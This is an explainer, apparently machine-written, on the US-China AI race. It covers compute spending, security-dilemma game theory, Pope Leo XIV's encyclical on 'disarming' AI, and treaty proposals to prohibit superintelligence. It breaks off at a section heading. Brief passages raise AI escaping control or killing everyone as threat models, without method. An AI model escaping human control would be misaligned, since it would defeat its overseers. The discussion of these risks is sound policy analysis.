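# Ending the AI arms race, and whether technical power confers a right to govern

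## What the AI arms race is and what its critics claim

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to develop more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before the others do. The main competitors in 2026 are a few American and Chinese companies and the two countries' governments, which variously fund, restrict and rely on the companies. Journalists and politicians often call the contest an arms race. That term is narrower and disputed, since in an arms race each side builds up because it fears the other side's build-up.

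Critics of the AI arms race claim that racing makes everyone less safe, including the racers, and that building the strongest systems gives no one a right to govern others. Pope Leo XIV combined these claims in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of May 2026, but a person can accept either one and reject the other.

### Who competes, and for what

The main American frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon matter mostly because they build the data centres that run these models. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai develop the leading models. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also spend heavily on AI, and Huawei makes AI chips.

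The US and Chinese governments both take part in the race. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) opens with Donald Trump's declaration on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Washington has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Beijing puts pressure on its companies. In a single month in the spring of 2024, ten government agencies called one leading Chinese developer to urge it to press ahead with home-grown models, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* (2025).

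Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, uses company guidance to put the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. That total covers all their capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses. Chinese companies spend far less. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites Goldman Sachs projections of about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, against $764 billion for the four American companies plus Oracle.

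Investors have begun to object to this spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow went from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and that its shares fell about 7% when it announced this. But customer demand, rather than a race, could explain at least part of the spending. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in the same week that demand still exceeded supply, and a company with customers waiting would build data centres whether or not it had a rival to fear.

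Most of the money buys compute, the computation used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in its data collection *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap between individual sites is wider. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

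The United States and China are much closer in the models themselves. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months, according to an undated Epoch AI tally. The lead changes faster among individual developers. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's composite index of model performance for about a year. Since February 2024 the top place has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November 2026, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max during the same period, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). An American developer's closest rival is therefore usually another American developer,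 even if its executives point to China when they speak to Congress.

The race is for customers, researchers and data as well as compute. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level in the competition for customers, with annual revenue rates of $81 billion and about $70 billion, according to Parekh's newsletter scoreboard, *AI* (2026). TIME reports, from an analysis of authors at a leading conference, that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States. Many of them move to America, though the share who work in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. It is harder to say who leads in data. According to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, China has over a billion internet users to learn from, while Western companies hold most of the global datasets and the business data.

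Military use makes a commercial rivalry a concern for governments. American officials defend the chip controls on national security grounds, and The Straits Times lists military AI among the main points of friction between the two countries.

### Scaling

Developers make AI models more capable by scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger models. The contest for stronger algorithms and larger datasets is therefore not mainly a contest of ideas that anyone with a good idea might enter.

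A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly has the model predict what comes next in a piece of text, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so doubling both the model's size and the amount of data requires four times the compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but developers have generally used the freed compute to train more capable models.

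The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or nearly seventyfold every three years, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The world's supply of computing power has grown more slowly. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods differ. If rates like these held, the largest training runs would take up a growing share of the world's AI chips, and one developer's gain would increasingly leave others short. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand already exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

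Few organisations can pay for the largest AI supercomputers. The leading one in 2025 cost about $7 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if trends continue, the leading one in 2030 will cost $200 billion, contain two million chips and need nine gigawatts of power. Companies own a growing share of these machines, while the share owned by governments and universities has shrunk.

Concentration also reinforces itself. In Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato describes how more data and compute give a company better models, which attract more users, who provide more data. He thinks this loop makes the entry of new competitors "structurally improbable".

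That may be too strong. DeepSeek was a start-up when its model alarmed Silicon Valley in early 2025. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also lets followers copy much of a leader's ability without paying to develop it from scratch. The US government accuses several Chinese companies of doing this without permission on an industrial scale, and China's government calls the accusations unfounded. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation removes about half of that lead. If that is right, compute can put a developer at the front but is a poor way to keep others from reaching it. Fortunato concedes that the arrangement he describes would break down if models became cheap and widely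 available.

### The security dilemma

Some participants in the AI arms race don't believe it is dangerous. The usual explanation for why the others race anyway is the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. The other side responds in kind, and both end up worse off than if neither had acted.

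Suppose two sides, A and B, can each either race or exercise restraint. Restraint here means any deliberate limit on the speed or kind of AI development, from a delayed release to a ban. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
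| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both sides like joint restraint best. A does better by holding back if it is sure that B will hold back (4 against 3), and by racing if it is sure that B will race (2 against 1), since it would otherwise be left behind. The same is true for B. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and two sides that both want restraint can end up racing only because they mistrust each other.

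The amount of trust they need depends on the stakes. If the numbers are treated as quantities, and *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, then restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better for A when *p* is above one half. But if A regards being left behind as a disaster and scores it −5 instead of 1, A must be more than 87.5% sure that B will hold back before it does the same. A politician who describes a rival's victory as the end of civilisation therefore raises how much assurance any agreement would have to provide, whether or not he means to.

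Reassurance helps here, through inspections, open records and small steps that each side can check. A different remedy is needed if A cares more about winning, so that racing alone is worth 4 to A and joint restraint only 3, while B's preferences stay the same. Racing is then A's best choice whatever B does, and B, seeing this, races too. Both finish with 2, although joint restraint would have given A 3 and B 4. Proving its good faith would not help B, since A would race even against a partner it trusted completely. Someone has to change what racing is worth to A, for instance with a penalty large enough to bring that 4 below 3. Inspections are still useful, because a breach must be detected before it can be punished. When both sides have A's preferences, the game is the prisoner's dilemma.

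In a version that is harder to resolve, A prefers even an open race to joint restraint because it expects to win, so it has no reason to want a deal. Others would have to pay it, coerce it, or persuade it that it has misjudged its chances or the value of winning. People disagree about whether the AI race has a point at which one side wins.

There is little evidence about which of these games the real competitors are playing. In September 2026, Connor Martin wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Taken literally, that wish for assurance fits the table above better than the textbook prisoner's dilemma, in which assurance alone would change nothing. Martin also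 points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them a reason to keep racing even with that assurance. The governments' line that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests they think racing is best whatever their rivals do, though it may also be a bargaining position.

Fear does seem to drive some of the behaviour. According to the Wall Street Journal, Beijing's anxiety over American models led it to put pressure on Chinese companies, DeepSeek's success followed nine months later, and that success "jolted American competition into overdrive". The term "arms race" describes this pattern. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* attacks the label from the left, arguing that executives and officials play up a Chinese threat to sell Americans a technology that most of them distrust.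 The charge may be fair about motives, but a build-up frightens the other side just as much when the stated reasons for it are insincere.

A second objection is that the United States and China are not competing for the same thing. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("The AI race is slipping out of control") summarises a Foreign Policy essay that begins with a 1957 US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. Washington built up to match, and the forecast turned out to be wrong. The essay suggests that Washington now watches the wrong measure, the quality of the best model, while Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy. If so, part of the American effort responds to a move China has not made. The security dilemma would be no milder, though, because a country that misreads its rival still arms itself.

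### Two separate claims

The safety claim is that competition makes accidents, misuse or war more likely than if the same technology were developed less hastily. This is a claim about consequences, so evidence can count for or against it.

According to the authority claim, building the most capable AI does not give the builder a right to rule, so builders who came to rule on that basis alone would do so wrongly, however well things went. No record of safe operation could refute this, because operating AI safely has no bearing on whether the builder has a right to rule.

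Suppose no AI system escapes control, nobody uses one to make a weapon, and the rivals never fight, but one company finishes the race far ahead. Within a few years its models run payments, hospital records and the power grid in forty countries, and its board decides who may use the models and on what terms. People in those countries cannot vote the board out or do without the company's services. The safety claim would be false in this case, but the authority claim would still apply.

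Or suppose that an elected government, answerable to courts and a free press, builds the strongest system itself. It hears that a rival state is two months behind, so it cuts safety testing from six months to two weeks, and the system does great damage. The government's right to decide came from its voters and constitution, not from the technology, so it usurped no power. The damage is still the kind that the safety claim predicts.

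It is better to keep objections about safety separate from objections about the right to govern, because they call for different replies. A defender of racing who shows that an American lead makes catastrophe less likely has answered a safety objection, but still has to explain why the people with the lead may decide for everyone else. Counting domination as a harm in itself can blur this distinction by making an unjust ruler one more safety failure.

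The second claim depends on a distinction between de facto power and legitimate authority. De facto power is the ability to make others act, or to set the options they choose from, with or without a right to do so. Legitimate authority is a right to make binding decisions for others, and someone can hold it without the means to enforce it.

Fortunato recounts in Social Europe that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models worldwide, and European users lost them overnight. The department could at least claim legal authority over Anthropic, an American company, but it exercised power over European users without any such authority.

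## Pope Leo XIV's argument for disarming AI

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, usually on a moral or social question. It is one of the highest forms of papal teaching, though popes seldom use one to declare a doctrine infallible. Leo XIV signed his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026 and published it on 25 May. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the condition of factory workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

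Leo wrote the text for everyone, Catholic or not. It has nearly 43,000 words, according to Geo News' *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026), and covers war, work and children as well as technology. His argument about AI and power is a small part of it, mostly between paragraphs 92 and 110. His proposals about weapons begin at paragraph 197.

### From the tool to its owners

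Leo starts from the claim that technology is not neutral (paragraphs 92 and 104). He writes that it "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it", which Maryann Cusimano Love quotes in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). His list, which puts users last, is a reply to the common view that a tool such as a knife can be used for good or harm and only the person holding it is to blame.

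Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants. Before any manager uses it, its developers have picked the past employees it learns from, defined a good employee as one who stays three years, and decided how many good applicants it may wrongly reject. Even a fair-minded manager inherits these choices and probably can't see them. Leo had cases like this in mind when he spoke at the Vatican about algorithms that use prejudiced data to block people's access to healthcare, employment and security.

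If a technology retains the choices of the people who build and fund it, it matters who those people are. Leo says in paragraphs 95 and 108 that a few firms control the platforms, the data and the compute, and that their control escapes public oversight. These are separate objections, because control can be concentrated and still be subject to oversight. For example, one company may own a country's whole electricity grid while a regulator sets its prices and a court hears complaints against it.

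The cost of the largest AI supercomputers supports Leo's first complaint, at least for compute. His second is too sweeping as a description of 2026, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed. But the Europeans who lost access had no say over the department either. A narrower version of his complaint is still true, because some governments can overrule some of these firms, but most of the people who depend on the firms can't.

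In paragraph 107, the most unusual step in his argument, Leo argues that successful alignment would not be enough if a small group chose the values. AI researchers use "alignment" for the work of making AI systems act on the values or intentions that people want them to have, and most of them treat its failure as the danger. Success would make the choice of values matter more, because a perfectly aligned model follows its developer's wishes in every conversation it has with hundreds of millions of people, rather than only some of the time.

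Leo objects to a few people choosing a model's values for everyone else, who can neither take part in the choice nor contest it. He can accept that someone has to choose, since a model whose developers declined to do so would get its values from whatever text they had trained it on. Better engineering can't meet his objection, so he ends with a demand about who controls AI.

### What paragraph 110 claims

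In paragraph 110, Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from the mentality of armed competition and from monopoly control. He says he is asking for more than regulation, but he is not rejecting the technology.

Regulation might not be enough for Leo. A law that made every new model pass a six-month safety test would slow all the competitors equally, but each would still be trying to build it first, and the winner would still own the result. Leo also wants to change that aim and who owns the result. A legislature can change ownership by breaking up companies or giving the public a share in them, but it has much less influence over the competitors' mentality.

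Leo wants disarmament to bring less rivalry and less concentration among AI developers, but these goals can also work against each other. Breaking up a monopoly creates competitors, and fifteen developers of similar strength might race harder than five. Slowing the competition could require the companies to agree on a pace, which would resemble a cartel. The obvious way to achieve both goals is public control over all the developers, but that would demand a lot of whichever public body exercised it.

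In the same paragraph, Leo denies that technical power "automatically" confers a right to govern. The word "automatically" leaves open that technical competence could be one reason for giving someone a say over AI, or even a condition of having one, without being sufficient by itself. A surgeon's skill, for example, doesn't entitle her to operate on a patient who hasn't agreed, but a patient's consent wouldn't make it right for an untrained person to operate.

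Leo seems comfortable with that. He said at the presentation that the Church does not "seek to displace those with expertise". Someone who thought engineers should have more votes than other people on AI policy, a kind of position philosophers have argued over since Plato, could therefore accept paragraph 110 as written. They would need a further argument for the extra votes, and Leo would probably dislike it.

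The claim that technical power doesn't confer a right to govern does have opponents, even though executives of frontier developers don't usually say that building a strong model entitles them to rule. Love reads the encyclical as an answer to technologists such as Elon Musk who regard humanity as a "biological boot loader", a small piece of start-up code whose job is to launch something more intelligent. If greater intelligence gives a being its claim on the future, the most capable system wouldn't need anyone's permission to govern.

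Authority can also pass to a company without anyone claiming it. The company decides what its models will and won't do, nobody else has the means to decide, and after some years courts, schools and ministries treat its rules as authoritative. On this reading, "automatically" describes this process as well as a bad inference. The reading goes beyond the sentence's literal meaning, but it fits the complaint about missing oversight in paragraph 108.

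Leo's main worry in this part of the encyclical is domination. He fears a technology that works well in the hands of owners whom nobody can remove. The claim that racing causes accidents, because rivals skimp on testing to save time, comes largely from other writers. Leo's own safety concern is about war. At the presentation he described autonomous weapons as "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively", and Geo News reports his warning that AI systems spread misinformation and could lead the world into unending war. A developer that invited outside inspectors to test its models for dangerous behaviour would make them safer, but it would do little to address paragraphs 92 to 110, because its board would still be in charge of the models.

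### What Leo asks for

Leo wants politics that is "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", as quoted by Geo News. Paragraph 106 of the encyclical applies this to the adoption of AI, which he thinks should at times be slower. Slowing adoption is different from slowing development, which a company would do by postponing its next training run. Hospitals could wait a year before letting a model sort emergency patients while developers kept racing at full speed, though weaker demand would eventually reduce the revenue that pays for the race. Geo News reported the encyclical as a call to slow development itself and to cool the competition between AI companies, so at least some of its first readers took it in this stronger sense.

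Leo wants rules on data ownership so that private companies are not the only owners (paragraph 108). One argument for this is that millions of people produce the data by writing, searching and talking, and no company could have made it alone. The proposal could mean a public trust that licenses data, a fee that companies pay, or a right for outside researchers to inspect training data. None of these would lower the biggest barrier for a new company, which would still need several billion dollars for computers even if it had free access to the best data in the world.

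His demands about war are firmer. In paragraphs 197 to 200 he insists on accountable human control over lethal force and calls for an international framework to curb the technological arms race. It is "not permissible", he writes, to entrust lethal decisions to AI systems. The word "accountable" matters here. An officer who approves eighty machine-selected targets an hour is formally in control of each strike, but he has 45 seconds for each one, and a court that later asked him why he chose a particular house would learn nothing. A rule that only required a human to press the button would permit this. Leo's wouldn't. (Governments have been discussing limits on such weapons at the United Nations since 2014.)

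He also calls just-war theory "outdated" because people have so often used it to justify any kind of war. The theory is the Church's traditional test of when a state may fight and how. US Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, was among the officials who had invoked it to defend the war against Iran. The theory includes requirements to tell fighters from civilians and to keep harm in proportion, which are among the most common reasons for objecting to weapons that pick their own targets. By dropping the theory, Leo gives up a familiar Catholic way of making that objection, though he can still base it on international humanitarian law, which contains both requirements.

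In paragraphs 204 and 205, Leo attacks what he calls "false realism", the belief that armed rivalry is how the world works and that anyone who plans for peace is naive. Elsewhere in the text, he complains that peace has come to look like "a fragile interval between conflicts".

Leo's attack on the belief that rivalry is inevitable could succeed in a security dilemma, where two sides race only because they mistrust each other. Their shared belief causes the race it predicts, so changing it could end the race. A government that would rather win than share restraint would race even without that belief, and Leo would have to persuade it that winning is worth less than it thinks. His case against domination could help, because it argues that a victory that leaves one side in charge of everyone else is not worth having, but it may not convince any government.

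### Where the argument comes from

Most of the ideas in Leo's argument are older than his papacy. Romano Guardini, a German priest and philosopher, argued in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that modern people had gained power faster than they had learned to use it well. Paul VI held in *Populorum Progressio* (1967) that growth alone is not real development, which must benefit each person and the whole person. Leo repeated that phrase at the presentation, explaining that "each" means nobody may be left at the margins of digital change and "whole" means a person is more than productivity or data.

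In *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis drew on Guardini to criticise the "technocratic paradigm", a habit of treating everything as material to be mastered. He warned that technology gives those with the knowledge and money to use it dominance over the rest of humanity. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, extended this criticism to AI. It objected to a few companies holding so much power over AI and warned that autonomous weapons could set off a destabilising arms race.

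Popes had also used the word "disarm" for a change of heart before Leo applied it to AI. John XXIII wrote in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, that disarmament would fail unless it reached people's souls as well as their arsenals. Leo himself called for a peace that was "unarmed and disarming" on the evening of his election in May 2025. Both this usage and Guardini's focus on character help explain why Leo has more to offer on the mentality behind the AI race than on how to set up an inspectorate or other body to restrain it.

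### The presentation and the months after it

Leo compared AI with nuclear technology when he presented the encyclical. He said the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament because every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. He argued that AI now had to be "disarmed" in a similar sense, "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He also said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

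The nuclear comparison covers both warheads, which the Church wants to abolish, and reactors, which it is willing to see everyone share. States can at least try to keep the two apart. That is harder with AI, because a model that helps one chemist find a medicine may help another design a poison, and a company can turn a civilian model to military use by signing a contract. Disarmament is also harder to verify when its target is a logic rather than warheads that inspectors can count. Leo knew that "disarm" was a strong word, and he said he had chosen it to attract attention and awaken consciences. The nuclear precedent is a mixed guide to policy. Decades of campaigning and negotiation have not abolished the weapons, but the world's stockpile has fallen to roughly a fifth of its Cold War peak.

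"Disarming, however, is not enough," Leo went on. "We must build." He took his image of building from the Bible, as he does in the encyclical, where he contrasts the Tower of Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls under Nehemiah. Love describes Babel as a proud technological ascent and Jerusalem as slower, decentralised work by a community. Through this contrast, Leo repeats his complaints about speed and concentration. He also implies that slower construction with more builders gives a better result, a claim that would need evidence in the case of AI.

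Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of AI models, had already spoken at the event, and Leo thanked him by name. In remarks that Anthropic (2026) published in full, Olah said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, pride, and ambition. He argued that good intentions do not remove these influences, so the world needs people outside them who pay close attention and are willing to say hard things.

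Olah's admission counts as evidence because he is in a position to know. It is less risky than it looks, since Anthropic's reputation rests partly on caution, and frankness in front of a pope suits that reputation. His remedy is also much milder than Leo's. Olah asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". The headline of Catholic Times' *Anthropic's Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation* calls this oversight, but a lab can listen to its critics and carry on as before. Leo's text calls for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight" and a political system that accepts its responsibility. If Olah is right that incentives sway even sincere people, they will also sway those people when they decide whether to heed a critic, so his diagnosis supports Leo's remedy better than his own.

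Olah named three subjects on which he wanted to hear from the Church: the duty to the global poor, human flourishing, and the nature of AI models. He didn't include control of the companies, though he did worry that AI development is concentrated in a handful of wealthy nations, and he admitted that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains. For now, a company's employees choose its model's character. Olah came closest to paragraph 107 when he said that "what character we choose" for a model is a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large.

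The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reported that Leo pressed for international dialogue in July. On 21 September, a Vatican official read out his short message to AI4Peace, a conference at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. According to Antena 3's *Papa Leon cere dezvoltarea unor noi sisteme AI care să conducă omenirea*, Leo asked for AI systems that serve the dignity of every person and strengthen the ties within the human family. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* described the message in much the same terms. The request is so general that any developer could endorse it without changing its plans.

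He was more pointed on 30 October, when he addressed AI researchers and experts at the Vatican. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he called it the "most urgent" challenge to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles for AI into practice. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports an address in which he gave AI scientists five points to consider.

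### Objections and replies

The encyclical is weakest on that question. Leo doesn't say who would decide that adoption is going too fast, who would hold the data if companies don't, or who would inspect the armies. The October speech is close to an admission of this, because the institutions still had to be identified five months after the encyclical appeared.

Leo can reply that a pope's job is to set out the ends and leave the means to people who know the field. He said at the presentation that the Church has no technical answers. Leo XIII took this approach in *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, and parliaments and unions turned his concern for workers into rules about wages and hours. The precedent is only partly helpful, because *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' associations that already existed and whose members could stop a factory by walking out. People whose loan application or hospital bed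 depends on an AI system have no comparable organisation and nothing to withhold.

Leo's argument faces a further difficulty, because any international body strong enough to restrain the frontier developers would itself hold great power over AI. Under paragraph 110, that technical power would not automatically give the body a right to govern either. Its design would determine whether disarmament ends domination or transfers it to the new body, so the details are part of the moral question and Leo can't leave them to specialists.

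Other critics will accept Leo's ideals but call him naive about adversaries. Their best argument uses his own standard. If democracies slow down and a dictatorship does not, the dictatorship may end up with the strongest systems, and the result is domination by people even harder to remove than a company's board. An appeal to conscience makes this more likely, because it works best on governments whose voters and newspapers can take it up. Americans can argue about whether Leo or Donald Trump is right in their public quarrel over the Iran war, but a government that censors its press can easily ignore the encyclical.

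Even the biblical story of Nehemiah gives these critics some support. Leo says the image of the walls does not justify closing oneself off or dividing people. But when hostile neighbours threatened to attack, the builders laid stones with one hand and held a weapon in the other, so they plainly did not think that good work alone would protect them.

Leo asks for an international framework that would bind all its members. This answers the crudest form of the objection, that he wants one side to disarm while its rival does not. It doesn't settle what a government should do before such a framework exists, or if a rival signs it and cheats. In attacking false realism, Leo shows that mistrust can be self-fulfilling, but he leaves open how much mistrust a particular rival deserves. His demand for accountable human control of lethal force is less vulnerable to the objection, because a state could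 adopt it alone. The state might lose some speed in battle, but it would keep the ability to explain and correct what its weapons do.

The last objection is that the Church's own record makes it a strange institution to tell technology companies that they have no automatic right to rule and that power needs independent oversight. The pope rules Vatican City as an absolute monarch, and earlier popes appointed the cardinals who elect him. In 1302 Boniface VIII declared that every human being must be subject to the pope, citing an authority he believed Christ had given to Peter and his successors. In living memory, bishops concealed the sexual abuse of children and resisted outside investigation.

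The charge of inconsistency is fair, and a critic may reasonably use it to ask for reform in the Church, but it has less force against Leo's argument. At the presentation, he asked for the Church to be "part of conversations" on AI. This is a request to be heard, and anyone who dislikes what he says can ignore him. It is no longer so easy to ignore a company whose models run the local hospital's records. The Church also has no AI models to sell, which gives it some of the independence that Olah was looking for, though it has plenty of other interests.

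Leo bases his view of human dignity on his faith, and readers who don't share it may find parts of *Magnifica Humanitas* unpersuasive. The argument in paragraphs 92 to 110 depends on that faith much less. An atheist can find out who owns the computers, who chose a given model's values, and whether anyone outside the company was able to object.

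## The case for slowing or stopping AI development by agreement

Leo XIV did not say who would slow AI down or by what rule. People who have tried to answer fall into two camps. One wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across nearly all tasks, until the world meets certain conditions. The other wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress without a general halt. Both want an agreement, because a company or country that slowed down alone would mostly hand its lead to a rival.

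A prohibition bars everyone from reaching a given level of capability, while pacing limits how fast developers may get there. A developer that improves its models half as fast still reaches that level, but takes twice as long.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised the best-known call for a prohibition in October 2025. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have since signed the statement.

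Signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). This unusual mix helped the organisers, who wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People who privately dislike a race are more likely to act against it once they know how many others dislike it too.

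The first condition is about safety and the second is about who has the right to decide. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would stay in place while the public didn't want one. But the organisers gave no test for either condition. They didn't say how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether buy-in from Americans would count as buy-in from Indonesians.

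The statement also sets no compute limit and no date. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took it to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for the next few years, and a developer could sign the statement and still build its next model.

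### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, has a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) goes through its fifteen articles. A conference version of the paper presents the treaty as what FLI's prohibition could look like in practice.

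The treaty works mainly by limiting compute, since chips are easier to count than ideas. It has these thresholds:

- Developers may train freely up to 10²² FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report their code, data and planned compute, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. An international technical body can pause it.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
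- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which is further training of a model that already exists.

These limits are low. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the model that alarmed Silicon Valley, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would let people keep using existing models but prohibit training new ones on the scale of GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1.

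Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a training run might get half of that in practice, so 16 of them would manage about 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate, a cheat who stayed within the cluster limit would pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

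Better algorithms would shorten that wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years the same ability would need a ninth of the compute, and the sixteen chips could reach it in about five months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh.

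For this reason the treaty restricts research as well. Signatories would have to control or forbid work on much more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread training across many sites. Narrow work such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because capabilities would still grow through better algorithms if the treaty limited only compute. They think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track.

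An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous vote. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. It is hard to imagine a superpower going along with this.

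The prohibition would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues leave the exact test for ending it to negotiators. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a years-long record of solving problems and agree on which methods work. They also suggest that any later development should happen in a globally monitored project.

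They acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, ending the American lead and giving governments tools that an authoritarian could abuse, such as lists of researchers to watch. On the last point, they argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They share Leo's fear of domination and offer it as a reason for a very intrusive treaty.

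The draft may already be partly out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research. They wrote that if such an AI existed, governments would also have to control inference, the everyday running of finished models, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains. Less than a year later, the head of Anthropic wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry. If he's right, MIRI has a stronger case for hurrying, but the treaty it drafted would be less effective.

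In November 2026, about 150 protesters made a similar demand at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, calling for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, according to an AFP report carried by the Greek site enikos.gr. Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen a few days later. The organisers, a movement called Stop The AI Race, had announced rallies in some 20 cities. One protester, a former software engineer, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only America slows down, China does. The protest was small, but its reasoning is close to what the companies' own executives say.

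### Pacing the frontier

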